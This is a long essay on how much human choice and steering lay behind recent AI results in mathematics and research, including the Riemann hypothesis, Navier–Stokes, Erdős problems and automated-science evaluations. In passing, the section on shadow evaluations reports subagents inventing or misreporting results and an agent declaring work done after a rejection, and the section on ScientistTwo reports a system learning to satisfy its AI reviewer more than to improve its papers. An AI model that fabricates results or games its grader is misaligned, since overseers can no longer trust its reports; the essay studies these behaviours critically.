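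It is less clear that Claude chose its question. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the work on the hypothesis, while according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Claude gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question. Either way, nobody suggested the new question. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it. But the share of zeros on the line was an old question with a published record to beat, and it was closely related to the one Sumner had set. Moving to a related problem that mathematicians already valued is easier than finding one that nobody had thought of.

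Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. The prompt for the Jacobian counterexample contained similar encouragement. The message after the 650 failures probably mattered most, and a harness could send it automatically.

Claude also did part of the selection. It offered to write up the finding, had subagents search 54 papers for earlier versions of it, and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked it before the company published the finding. It is unknown how many other staff members made equally unreasonable requests that led nowhere.

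### What Alpöge supplied and what Claude supplied

In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The best evidence of who did what is his announcement letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Alpöge credits himself with two contributions. He directed his work with Claude toward combining two quite different ideas, both of which appeared in a "toy setting", a simpler problem with some of the same structure. He then guided the work to the right full-sized setting, analogous to the toy. After that, he writes, Claude left him in awe tens of times and far outpaced him near the end.

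The letter gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof of that version relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is measured with derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Work in the toy setting suggested a substitute, a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which mimics multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need a chain of about 1,000. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians.

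Some of the credit is impossible to divide. Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to theta lifts, so either of them could have thought of using theta lifts first. The letter is also a participant's account, written in a celebratory mood days after the event.

The letter's timeline covers 41 days, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on Stepanov determinants, to 16 November, when the proof of the generalised hypothesis was complete. That starting point suggests that one of the two combined ideas came from OpenAI's model, since Alpöge describes one of them as new and shocking and the final argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. If so, Alpöge's contribution was to see within weeks how the model's idea might be used.

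The Lean and Mathlib communities have confirmed that the proof is correct. But it is millions of lines long, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the outline in the letter does not make sense to experts. This makes the human contribution harder to judge, because until mathematicians understand the argument, they can't say whether the hard part was choosing the combination or working out the dozens of steps that Claude supplied afterwards.

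### Could Claude have done it alone?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found the proof by itself. He writes that Alpöge gave extensive guidance over several months rather than simply asking for a solution. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics: "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Quanta Magazine likewise writes that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide.

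*用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports that some replies to Alpöge's posts give him far less credit, saying that Claude proved the hypothesis and he merely pulled the trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively. He was not writing about Alpöge's role, but if he is right, the human part should be automated too, at least in mathematics, because a proposed combination of ideas that leads to a proof has passed such a test.

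Marcus is right about what happened, although "months" seems to include the pair's earlier work on other problems, since the timeline covers 41 days. That doesn't settle what could have happened without guidance. The closest thing to a control is Sumner's request in August, when Claude received the same problem with no mathematical guidance and did not solve it. This supports Marcus, but at least two other things had changed by November. The newest models were better, and OpenAI had published the result with which Alpöge's timeline begins. The comparison can't show whether the guide or one of these other changes made the difference.

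Choosing the problem was probably a larger contribution than it looks. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A week before the announcement, human forecasters on the site Metaculus put the date at about 2035. A program that divided its budget according to Claude's estimates would have spent almost nothing on the problem.

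### Whether a search over pairs would have worked

If Alpöge's hint was a pair of ideas, a program could in principle have found it by trying pairs. A thousand techniques make about half a million pairs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. At $1,000 per attempt, trying every pair once would cost about $500 million. If each attempt instead took about $100,000, as the AES project did, the total would be about $50 billion.

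Alpöge's hint specified the setting as well as the pair. With 100 plausible settings, half a million pairs become 50 million combinations. The right combination might also have looked no better than the wrong ones for some time, because a proof checker only accepts a finished proof, and this one still needed tens of surprising steps after the hint. A program that spent a few hours on each combination might have tried the right one and abandoned it before making any detectable progress.

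A narrower search looks more realistic. Szegedy's remark about timing suggests that part of Alpöge's skill lay in returning to an old problem just after a new tool had appeared. A program could do this systematically by checking whether each new result helps with any famous problem. The October release contained 372 results, so pairing each with 100 famous problems would take 37,200 attempts, or about $37 million at $1,000 each. This restriction would cut the number of pairs by more than 90%, though it wouldn't solve the problem of recognising early promise.

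Someone could test how much the hint was worth. The test would need a model whose training data ends before the proof became public, with access only to papers from before Alpöge started work and to OpenAI's October results. Different groups of runs would receive:

- the hypothesis alone
- the hypothesis and the two ideas
- the hypothesis, the two ideas and the setting
- the hypothesis and two ideas drawn at random from a long list

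The researchers would record how many runs in each group reached the chain of theta lifts and how many reached a proof. If runs with the hypothesis alone sometimes succeeded, Marcus would be wrong. If only the runs with the setting succeeded, a search over pairs would not have been enough.

It would take less work to start by having the model rank all the pairs by how promising they are and checking where Alpöge's pair lands, much as Wren did for fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Both versions have the same weakness as the fish-oil tests, because the researchers already know the answer. Using an open problem would avoid this, but nobody would know which hint to give.

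### Navier–Stokes after a rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that it can when a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

People chose the problem, prompted by a rumour. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI had a promising new model in training, so it tried the model on every Millennium problem that was still open and a few other problems.

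Its researchers then made a series of decisions:

1. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Two versions would yield a proof that flows stay smooth, and two would yield a disproof.
2. They also set easier problems. One was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, for the version with no outside force.
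3. They took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and passed these on to the others.

A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work took about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude's bound on the zeta zeros. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) mentions an estimated cost of more than $10 million.

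None of these decisions required an idea about fluids, and software could imitate most of them. A program can list every version of a problem and assign each one to a group. Moving agents towards a problem when an easier related one is solved is the kind of choice that a tree search makes with its formula. The follow-up prompts already drew on the agents' own intermediate results. OpenAI's people steered the work by dividing agents among problems, and a program should be able to learn to do this, although no experiment has compared people with a program here.

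The rumour was also useful, even though it was wrong. OpenAI later learned that it was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, not Navier–Stokes. Believing that the problem was within reach seems to have been enough to get the work started, much as a target exponent helped AlphaEvolve with its Nikodym sets.

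It is disputed whether anything more specific than encouragement reached OpenAI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing the approach of using an outside force to create a breakdown, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on it. Woit passed on a rumour that some information about Buckmaster and Alpöge's methods might have reached OpenAI. At a briefing covered by Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company's, saying, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." The magazine adds that OpenAI's solution of Navier–Stokes did follow a similar method to theirs. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. On the public evidence, the agents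 found the approach with light management, but they may have had an indirect hint.

### Four thousand problems, mostly with one prompt each

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained far more results, with less steering of each. It included 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so in those cases a person had no conversation in which to give hints.

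OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model produced something publishable on 372 of them, or about 9%. By Leech and colleagues' count, it fully solved 63% of those 372, which is about 234 problems or 6% of all those posed, and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at this level.

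If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A 6% hit rate is hundreds of times higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier illustration. At that rate there is little need for clever searching, because attempting fifty problems would give about a 95% chance of solving at least one.

The list of problems still came from outside the model. Mathematicians had asked each question, failed to answer it and thought it worth recording, so the list reflects human judgment about which questions matter. The release is good evidence that a model needs little help once it has a good question, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have written the list itself.

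The most celebrated result in the release is a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected any such proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it instead revealed hidden connections between old ones, and relied in part on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered. The proof is probably the best evidence that combining existing ideas can lead to progress on the deepest problems. But OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard one-prompt procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing than the rest, so a single prompt may well not have been enough.

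Two results in theoretical computer science also seem to have begun with little human mathematics. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published slightly faster algorithms for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and for finding shortest paths between all points of a network. Researchers had widely assumed neither improvement was possible. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. They credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

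Both problems were famous, so choosing them took little insight. In both cases, people did most of their work after the discovery, making the results stronger or easier to understand. That work would count as steering only if it changed what the model worked on next.

### Sweeping a list and working on one paper

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, now collected on a public website, and they are often used to test AI. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 of them, and published the results at the end of January 2026. People graded the roughly 200 candidate solutions that passed the agent's own checks and found about two-thirds of them wrong. Many of the others answered a trivial reading of the question, while 13 solved the problem Erdős meant. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature that the website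 had not recorded, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

People supplied the list and graded the answers but gave no guidance on individual problems. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. Daniel Litt's *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work* describes the same effect as a vast increase in "semi-expert attention". Many listed problems have never had an afternoon of a competent person's full attention, and a model can now give that to all of them.

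Most of Litt's talk, from about spring 2026, concerns a very different use of AI, in which mathematicians try to improve one paper they know well. The clearest example is a lemma from his paper with Thomas Krämer and Marco Maculan. They had shown that a certain map attached to a cubic threefold (a three-dimensional shape defined by a cubic equation) has rank 50 or 51, and they wanted to know which.

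No model could prove that the rank was at most 50 when asked directly, and the mathematicians also failed after an hour or two of trying. They then worked out some examples of a related map, saw a pattern, and guessed a geometric description of it. They asked Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove this guess. The model returned an essentially correct proof that used several rather obscure facts, and the rank is 50.

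The final prompt was very plain. All the steering was in the statement to prove, which took substantial human work to find. Litt judged that existing tools could not find it by themselves. A problem taken from a list has already been stated, but when a problem comes up in the middle of a paper, the right statement may not exist yet.

Litt made that judgment several models ago, and sweeps have since moved well beyond obscure questions. The October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems rated most important in an AI-made ranking. But those proofs were also of existing statements, so the release doesn't show whether newer models could have come up with the geometric guess. A direct test would be to give a model Litt's draft from before the guess and ask it to settle the rank, without saying which description to look for.

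Litt's group also used AI to gather material for new conjectures. Codex helped Litt write tools that he used to find thousands of examples of a type of object people had previously constructed by hand, and these examples were very useful. A program could do much of that work, but Litt still decided what to collect and which patterns were worth stating.

### The failures that nobody reports

The successes so far can't show how much steering was necessary, because nobody publishes most of the failures. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August, presented what it called a selection of ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. An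 expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint, and also asked about the people and time involved.

Without the number of problems attempted, the cost per solution is unclear. If the model solved every problem it tried, each solution cost $2,000. If it failed on another 100 at the same price, each solution cost $22,000. The October release did give a total, reporting 372 results from about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues compare this with the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

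Because most failures go unreported, it is hard to tell how much steering helps, as well as how much the results cost. Measuring the effect of steering would require comparing how often steered and unsteered attempts succeed on similar problems, but published cases include only the successes. If mathematicians steer most attempts at the hardest problems, most successes on those problems will involve steering, whether or not it helped. Litt, who is more open about failures than most, mentions that many other attempts to improve the same paper with AI failed and left dozens of pages of wrong arguments.

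Even the successful results come with little documentation. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. Woit argues that mathematicians should borrow a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to explain how they got the result, including what prompts they used and when. An independent advisory group on mathematics and AI has also called for such details. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice for the October release.

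Bylines don't show who suggested an approach, because they reflect each company's policy on credit. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI signs its recent results as a company and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Litt adds that bad incentives make AI capabilities hard to evaluate and that the degree of autonomy is often unclear. A company selling a model has a reason to describe its results as autonomous.

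Fixed sets of problems with public results would be better evidence. Epoch AI, a research institute, has assembled a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Models work without internet access, but with a stored collection of papers and with tools such as a computer algebra system. Failures are counted as well as successes. Testing models on each problem with and without a mathematician's hint would directly measure how much the hint helps.

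| Result | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | What people said during the work | Who selected the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on zeta zeros | Sumner set the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude ended up on a related question | Claude | "Keep going" and similar, and a request to try again | Claude offered to write it up, and Anthropic published it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge supplied the combination and the setting, and Claude many of the later steps | Mathematical guidance, apparently less towards the end | Alpöge |
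| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, after a rumour | Mostly the agents, within the versions they received | The Euler solution, calls for variety, and findings from other groups | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI, with about 4,000 existing problems | The model, in most cases | Nothing after the first prompt, in most cases | OpenAI published results on 372 problems |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Unclear, but both were famous problems | Anthropic's model produced the proof | Unclear | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
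| Minimum spanning tree | Unclear, but the problem was famous | GPT-6.2 Astra | Very little mathematics, by the researchers' account | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems | Google DeepMind, from a public list | Aletheia | No guidance on individual problems | Human graders, who kept 13 of about 200 candidates |
| Rank of the cubic threefold map | Litt and his co-authors | They found the statement to prove, and Gemini found the proof | A request to prove or disprove their guess | Litt and his co-authors |

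## Open-ended research with no automatic check

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean, so somebody has to read and judge the work. This makes tests of open-ended research slow and rare, and their results are easy to dispute.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far, using a method called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. It works on the question and writes its own paper. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as if they were reviewing for a conference.

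The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. "Personas" studies the personality of language models. Training a model to be more formal or cheerful changes its weights, and the paper examines whether these changes behave like coordinates, so that developers could measure traits separately and combine them.

The "TabPFN" paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records, by reading examples in their input. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects changes that reduce accuracy, ignores harmless ones, and works before anyone knows the right answers.

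The original authors wrote both questions and tried not to hint at promising approaches. But the TabPFN question still narrowed the search considerably, because it listed four special features of these models and required a method that would work worse, or not at all, on ordinary models. People therefore supplied the area, the question and arguably part of the approach.

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had a computer with open internet access, credit for renting GPUs, $3,000 of model credit, and six days. It could check its remaining time and money at any point. For feedback, it could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form, or to three outside AI reviewing tools.

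Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They patched a fault in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for more readable drafts. They gave no advice on either research question.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
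| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 ("Reject") | 1 ("Strong Reject") |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of the five traits it studied. He also thought the paper's main measure might be circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it.

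In the TabPFN project, the agent tried several ways of using the model's internal workings, found that none beat ordinary methods, and concluded that no such approach could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the resulting paper, called this argument "proof by example". He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent tested do not work. The agent's measurements may well have been right, but they were far too little to support such a general conclusion.

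Both graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and both noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early approaches. The agents also did all the engineering, including repairing rented GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators. Nine of the 11 surveyed before the experiment had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

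The agents could therefore propose a sensible approach and do the technical work, but they failed at deciding whether to give a disappointing idea a better test or move on to another.

### What went wrong over six days

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures.

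The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. They relied on small hand-made datasets or on artificial changes to real data. Each agent also began with its most ambitious idea, so these weak tests eliminated the best ideas first. If a small experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one failure will lose 70% of the ideas that would have worked. In a search with thousands of runs, another run might recover a lost idea, but each of these agents had only one project.

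**Backtracking.** Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and ignored the other two. It also gave up its intended main claim, that trained traits would carry over to other behaviour, when an early test showed no effect. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project defending a negative result.

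The harness was meant to prevent this. It required 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents could also have given the problem to a subagent with an empty context, but they rarely did. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

**Responding to criticism.** In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagents never accepted a draft. Many of their objections matched those of the human graders, including the complaint about hand-picked traits. But the reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They responded mostly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. According to Africa, the agent's ideas became more limited and duller with every hypothesis it gave up.

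**Managing time and money.** The Personas agent used just over a third of its model credit, and the TabPFN agent about 41%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents learn from human writing how long work takes, and don't realise how much they can do in an hour.

The agents followed their instructions less and less as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used the paid outside review mentioned in its instructions.

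The agents were at least honest about their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

### Changing the model and the harness

Some of these failures look easy to fix in software, since a harness can keep the agent running until the money runs out. Kirgis and colleagues tried this when they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop gave it a new review and restarted it.

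The loop stopped this agent from quitting early, but the agent still spent its budget badly. It used all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, so it had little left by the time it tested a promising one on a larger scale, and it wrote the paper with a few hundred dollars. The agent found and used real data that had changed naturally, but its experiments were again too small and the paper contributed nothing new.

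After two pilot runs, the team also gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked for changes to the harness that would prevent the same failures. This resembles the step in GEPA where a model reads failed runs and rewrites the prompt. Fable made broad changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

GEPA would have tested each rewrite and discarded the bad ones. In open-ended research, each test takes another run of several days and another expert review. A search over 100 prompts could cost $300,000 in model credit and would need 100 reviews by people who know the question well.

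AI reviewers could make such a search practical if they were reliable. Kirgis and colleagues think models may be better at judging research than doing it, because the agents' own reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

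### How much two papers can show

These results come from two papers and five runs, including the two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One member of the core team co-wrote the original TabPFN paper, and some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team disclosed all of this and published the reviews. Bias probably doesn't explain much of the low scores, since the agents' own reviewers made many of the same criticisms.

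The original researchers had spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their budgets unused and the graders objected mainly to poor choices.

The choice of models is now a bigger limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger ones. The team also could not test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the evaluations regularly, but they do not appear to have published a follow-up as of early December 2026.

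### The AI Scientist and its three submissions

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* used ordinary peer review to evaluate The AI Scientist. The developers gave the system the theme of a workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked, and submitted three of its papers with the organisers' permission. One received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance.

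The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three typical human papers would have had at most one accepted about 22% of the time, so a sample of three is too small to show whether the system was below average. The developers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The system wrote every word, but people did much of the selecting. They picked three ideas out of 161. For each idea, they later picked one experiment and one write-up, from 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups in total. Wen, Si and colleagues had put the number of candidates at 256. For one paper, people also found suitable datasets, changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, and chose an idea that fitted a dataset on pests.

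As the developers point out, the three papers would have existed without this filtering, but somebody would still have had to find them among the others.

The automatic reviewer could not have done this reliably. It accepted 52% of the 2025 ICLR papers the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. In a NeurIPS experiment, a second human committee accepted 17% of the papers the first committee had rejected and rejected 52% of those the first had accepted.

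If 5% of a system's papers deserve acceptance, only about 8% of the papers that the automatic reviewer accepts would deserve it, compared with about 13% of those that a human committee accepts. On an earlier sample, telling the reviewer in its prompt to reject papers when unsure cut its false-positive rate from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers it missed from 15% to 41%.

### ScientistTwo and the same model on easier ground

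*ScientistTwo* reports much better results with one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.8, at a similar cost. Its developers took 107 machine learning papers from leading conferences and asked the system to improve on the method in each. It succeeded on 86. The median gain was 7.7% and the mean was 25.2%, so a few large gains pull up the average. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

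The two tests differ mainly in what the system received at the start. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had a question and had to work out what would count as a good answer. ScientistTwo had a published method with working code, datasets and measures of success. It listed the method's weaknesses, then looked for ways to remove them. When an idea failed, the score showed this quickly, and the system could move on to another. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also notes that the tasks came with executable metrics, and that most of the evidence comes from the developers.

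Within each problem, software chose the best idea and decided when the paper was ready. The developers reported ratings for all 86 papers, which avoids the selection problem in The AI Scientist's experiment. The 21 failed attempts produced no papers to rate.

Two AI reviewers graded the papers. One of them, ScholarPeer, also guided the system's revisions, while the developers kept the other separate. On 49 of the problems, they measured how each round of revision changed the verdicts:

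| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The system's papers did better with both reviewers after the first round, but only with ScholarPeer after the second. The drop in the last column is just two papers, so it could be chance. Still, in the second round the system seems to have learned more about getting good reviews from ScholarPeer than about writing better papers.

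The separate reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the lenient tool from the shadow evaluations. It rejected all 46 papers from seven earlier systems, but its approval is still weak evidence that an expert would approve. AI reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score 75 AI-written papers and found that GPT-5.4's scores correlated only weakly with the others' (about 0.32).

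The human ratings are more convincing. Nine experienced reviewers read 33 of ScientistTwo's papers and rated them as good as accepted human-written papers overall, a little worse on methods and better on experiments. The developers say the system does not yet consistently match the papers that conferences highlight, and that it needs to move beyond local refinements.

They also tested whether the system could build on its own work. It improved a method for splitting text into tokens by 10.9%, then started from that result and gained another 9.6%, and then 8.2%. A program can evidently keep a line of research going for a while, but it worked on the same question each time.

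### A robot biologist

In biology, an experiment can settle whether a hypothesis is true without relying on anyone's opinion. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), an announcement from the Swedish university Chalmers, describes a robot scientist that works on baker's yeast. It is a new version of Eve, a laboratory robot built for drug discovery, with language models and automated reasoning added.

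The researchers gave the system extensive knowledge about yeast, including its genome, metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system found biological questions, proposed experiments to answer them, evaluated the results, and used them to update its knowledge before the next round. So it chose specific questions within an area that people had set. Chalmers reports new biological discoveries but does not say who decided which ones to publish.

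An experiment can't show that a hypothesis was worth testing. Ross King, the senior author, says that people are still needed to set priorities, interpret the wider context and develop research programmes. He and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova say the system handles the more routine part of forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

| System | Who set the area | Who chose the question | Who selected the output | Who judged it |
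|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | The original authors | The original authors | Nobody, as both main runs were graded | The original authors |
| The AI Scientist | Its developers, through the workshop's theme | The system proposed ideas and people picked three | People, at each stage | Workshop reviewers |
| ScientistTwo | Its developers, by choosing 107 papers | The developers, who asked for a better method each time | Software, with all 86 successes reported | Two AI reviewers and nine people |
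| Chalmers' robot | The researchers, by choosing yeast | The system | Unclear | Laboratory experiments |

None of these four trials shows an agent choosing a question entirely by itself and then convincing independent experts that the answer mattered. Fujimura's agent chose its own questions in five runs, but only AI models have graded those papers.

### What the companies' own figures measure

Two AI companies now publish figures on how their agents perform on real research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

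These tasks came from people who had already decided that the work was worth doing and who probably avoided giving agents work that seemed hopeless. The tasks are also short. If a project consisted of five such tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five on the first attempt only about 2% of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

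Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads sounds closer to choosing a direction. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic rates AI involvement in its work on a scale from Epoch AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. "Leads" here appears to mean AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not reach full autonomy on any of the work Anthropic measured.

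An agent can therefore lead a task it didn't choose. If the nurse asked an agent to find out whether falls cluster after the shift change and then only supervised, the agent would have led the study. A high-level prompt may leave the approach open, so the 26% probably includes some cases where the agent chose the method.

Some of the tasks that Anthropic counted may involve choosing what to study. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed types. If one of these types is deciding which experiment to run next, Claude's level on it would be far more informative than the overall share. Having people check the ratings would also help, because Claude researched how each type of task was done and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

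Outsiders have trouble checking how much all this speeds up research. METR's evaluators saw internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

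### Forecasts of automated research

In many forecasts of explosive AI progress, AI systems soon take over AI research. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

A speed-up is only indirect evidence that AI can choose directions. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes

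1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that researchers spend 20% of their time choosing directions and judging results, and that agents make everything else 100 times faster. Research would then go about 4.8 times faster, with people still choosing every direction.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that human judgement may be a minor bottleneck if companies can make models much better just by raising measurable scores. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this approach to speed up progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not to cause an explosion in AI progress generally.

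Fully automating AI research would mean replacing researchers' judgement about what to work on, as well as speeding up their work. New shadow evaluations could test part of this, since an AI that can replace that judgement should at least be able to answer the questions in them well enough to get a paper accepted. A harder version would give the agent only the research area and have the same experts grade the question it chose.
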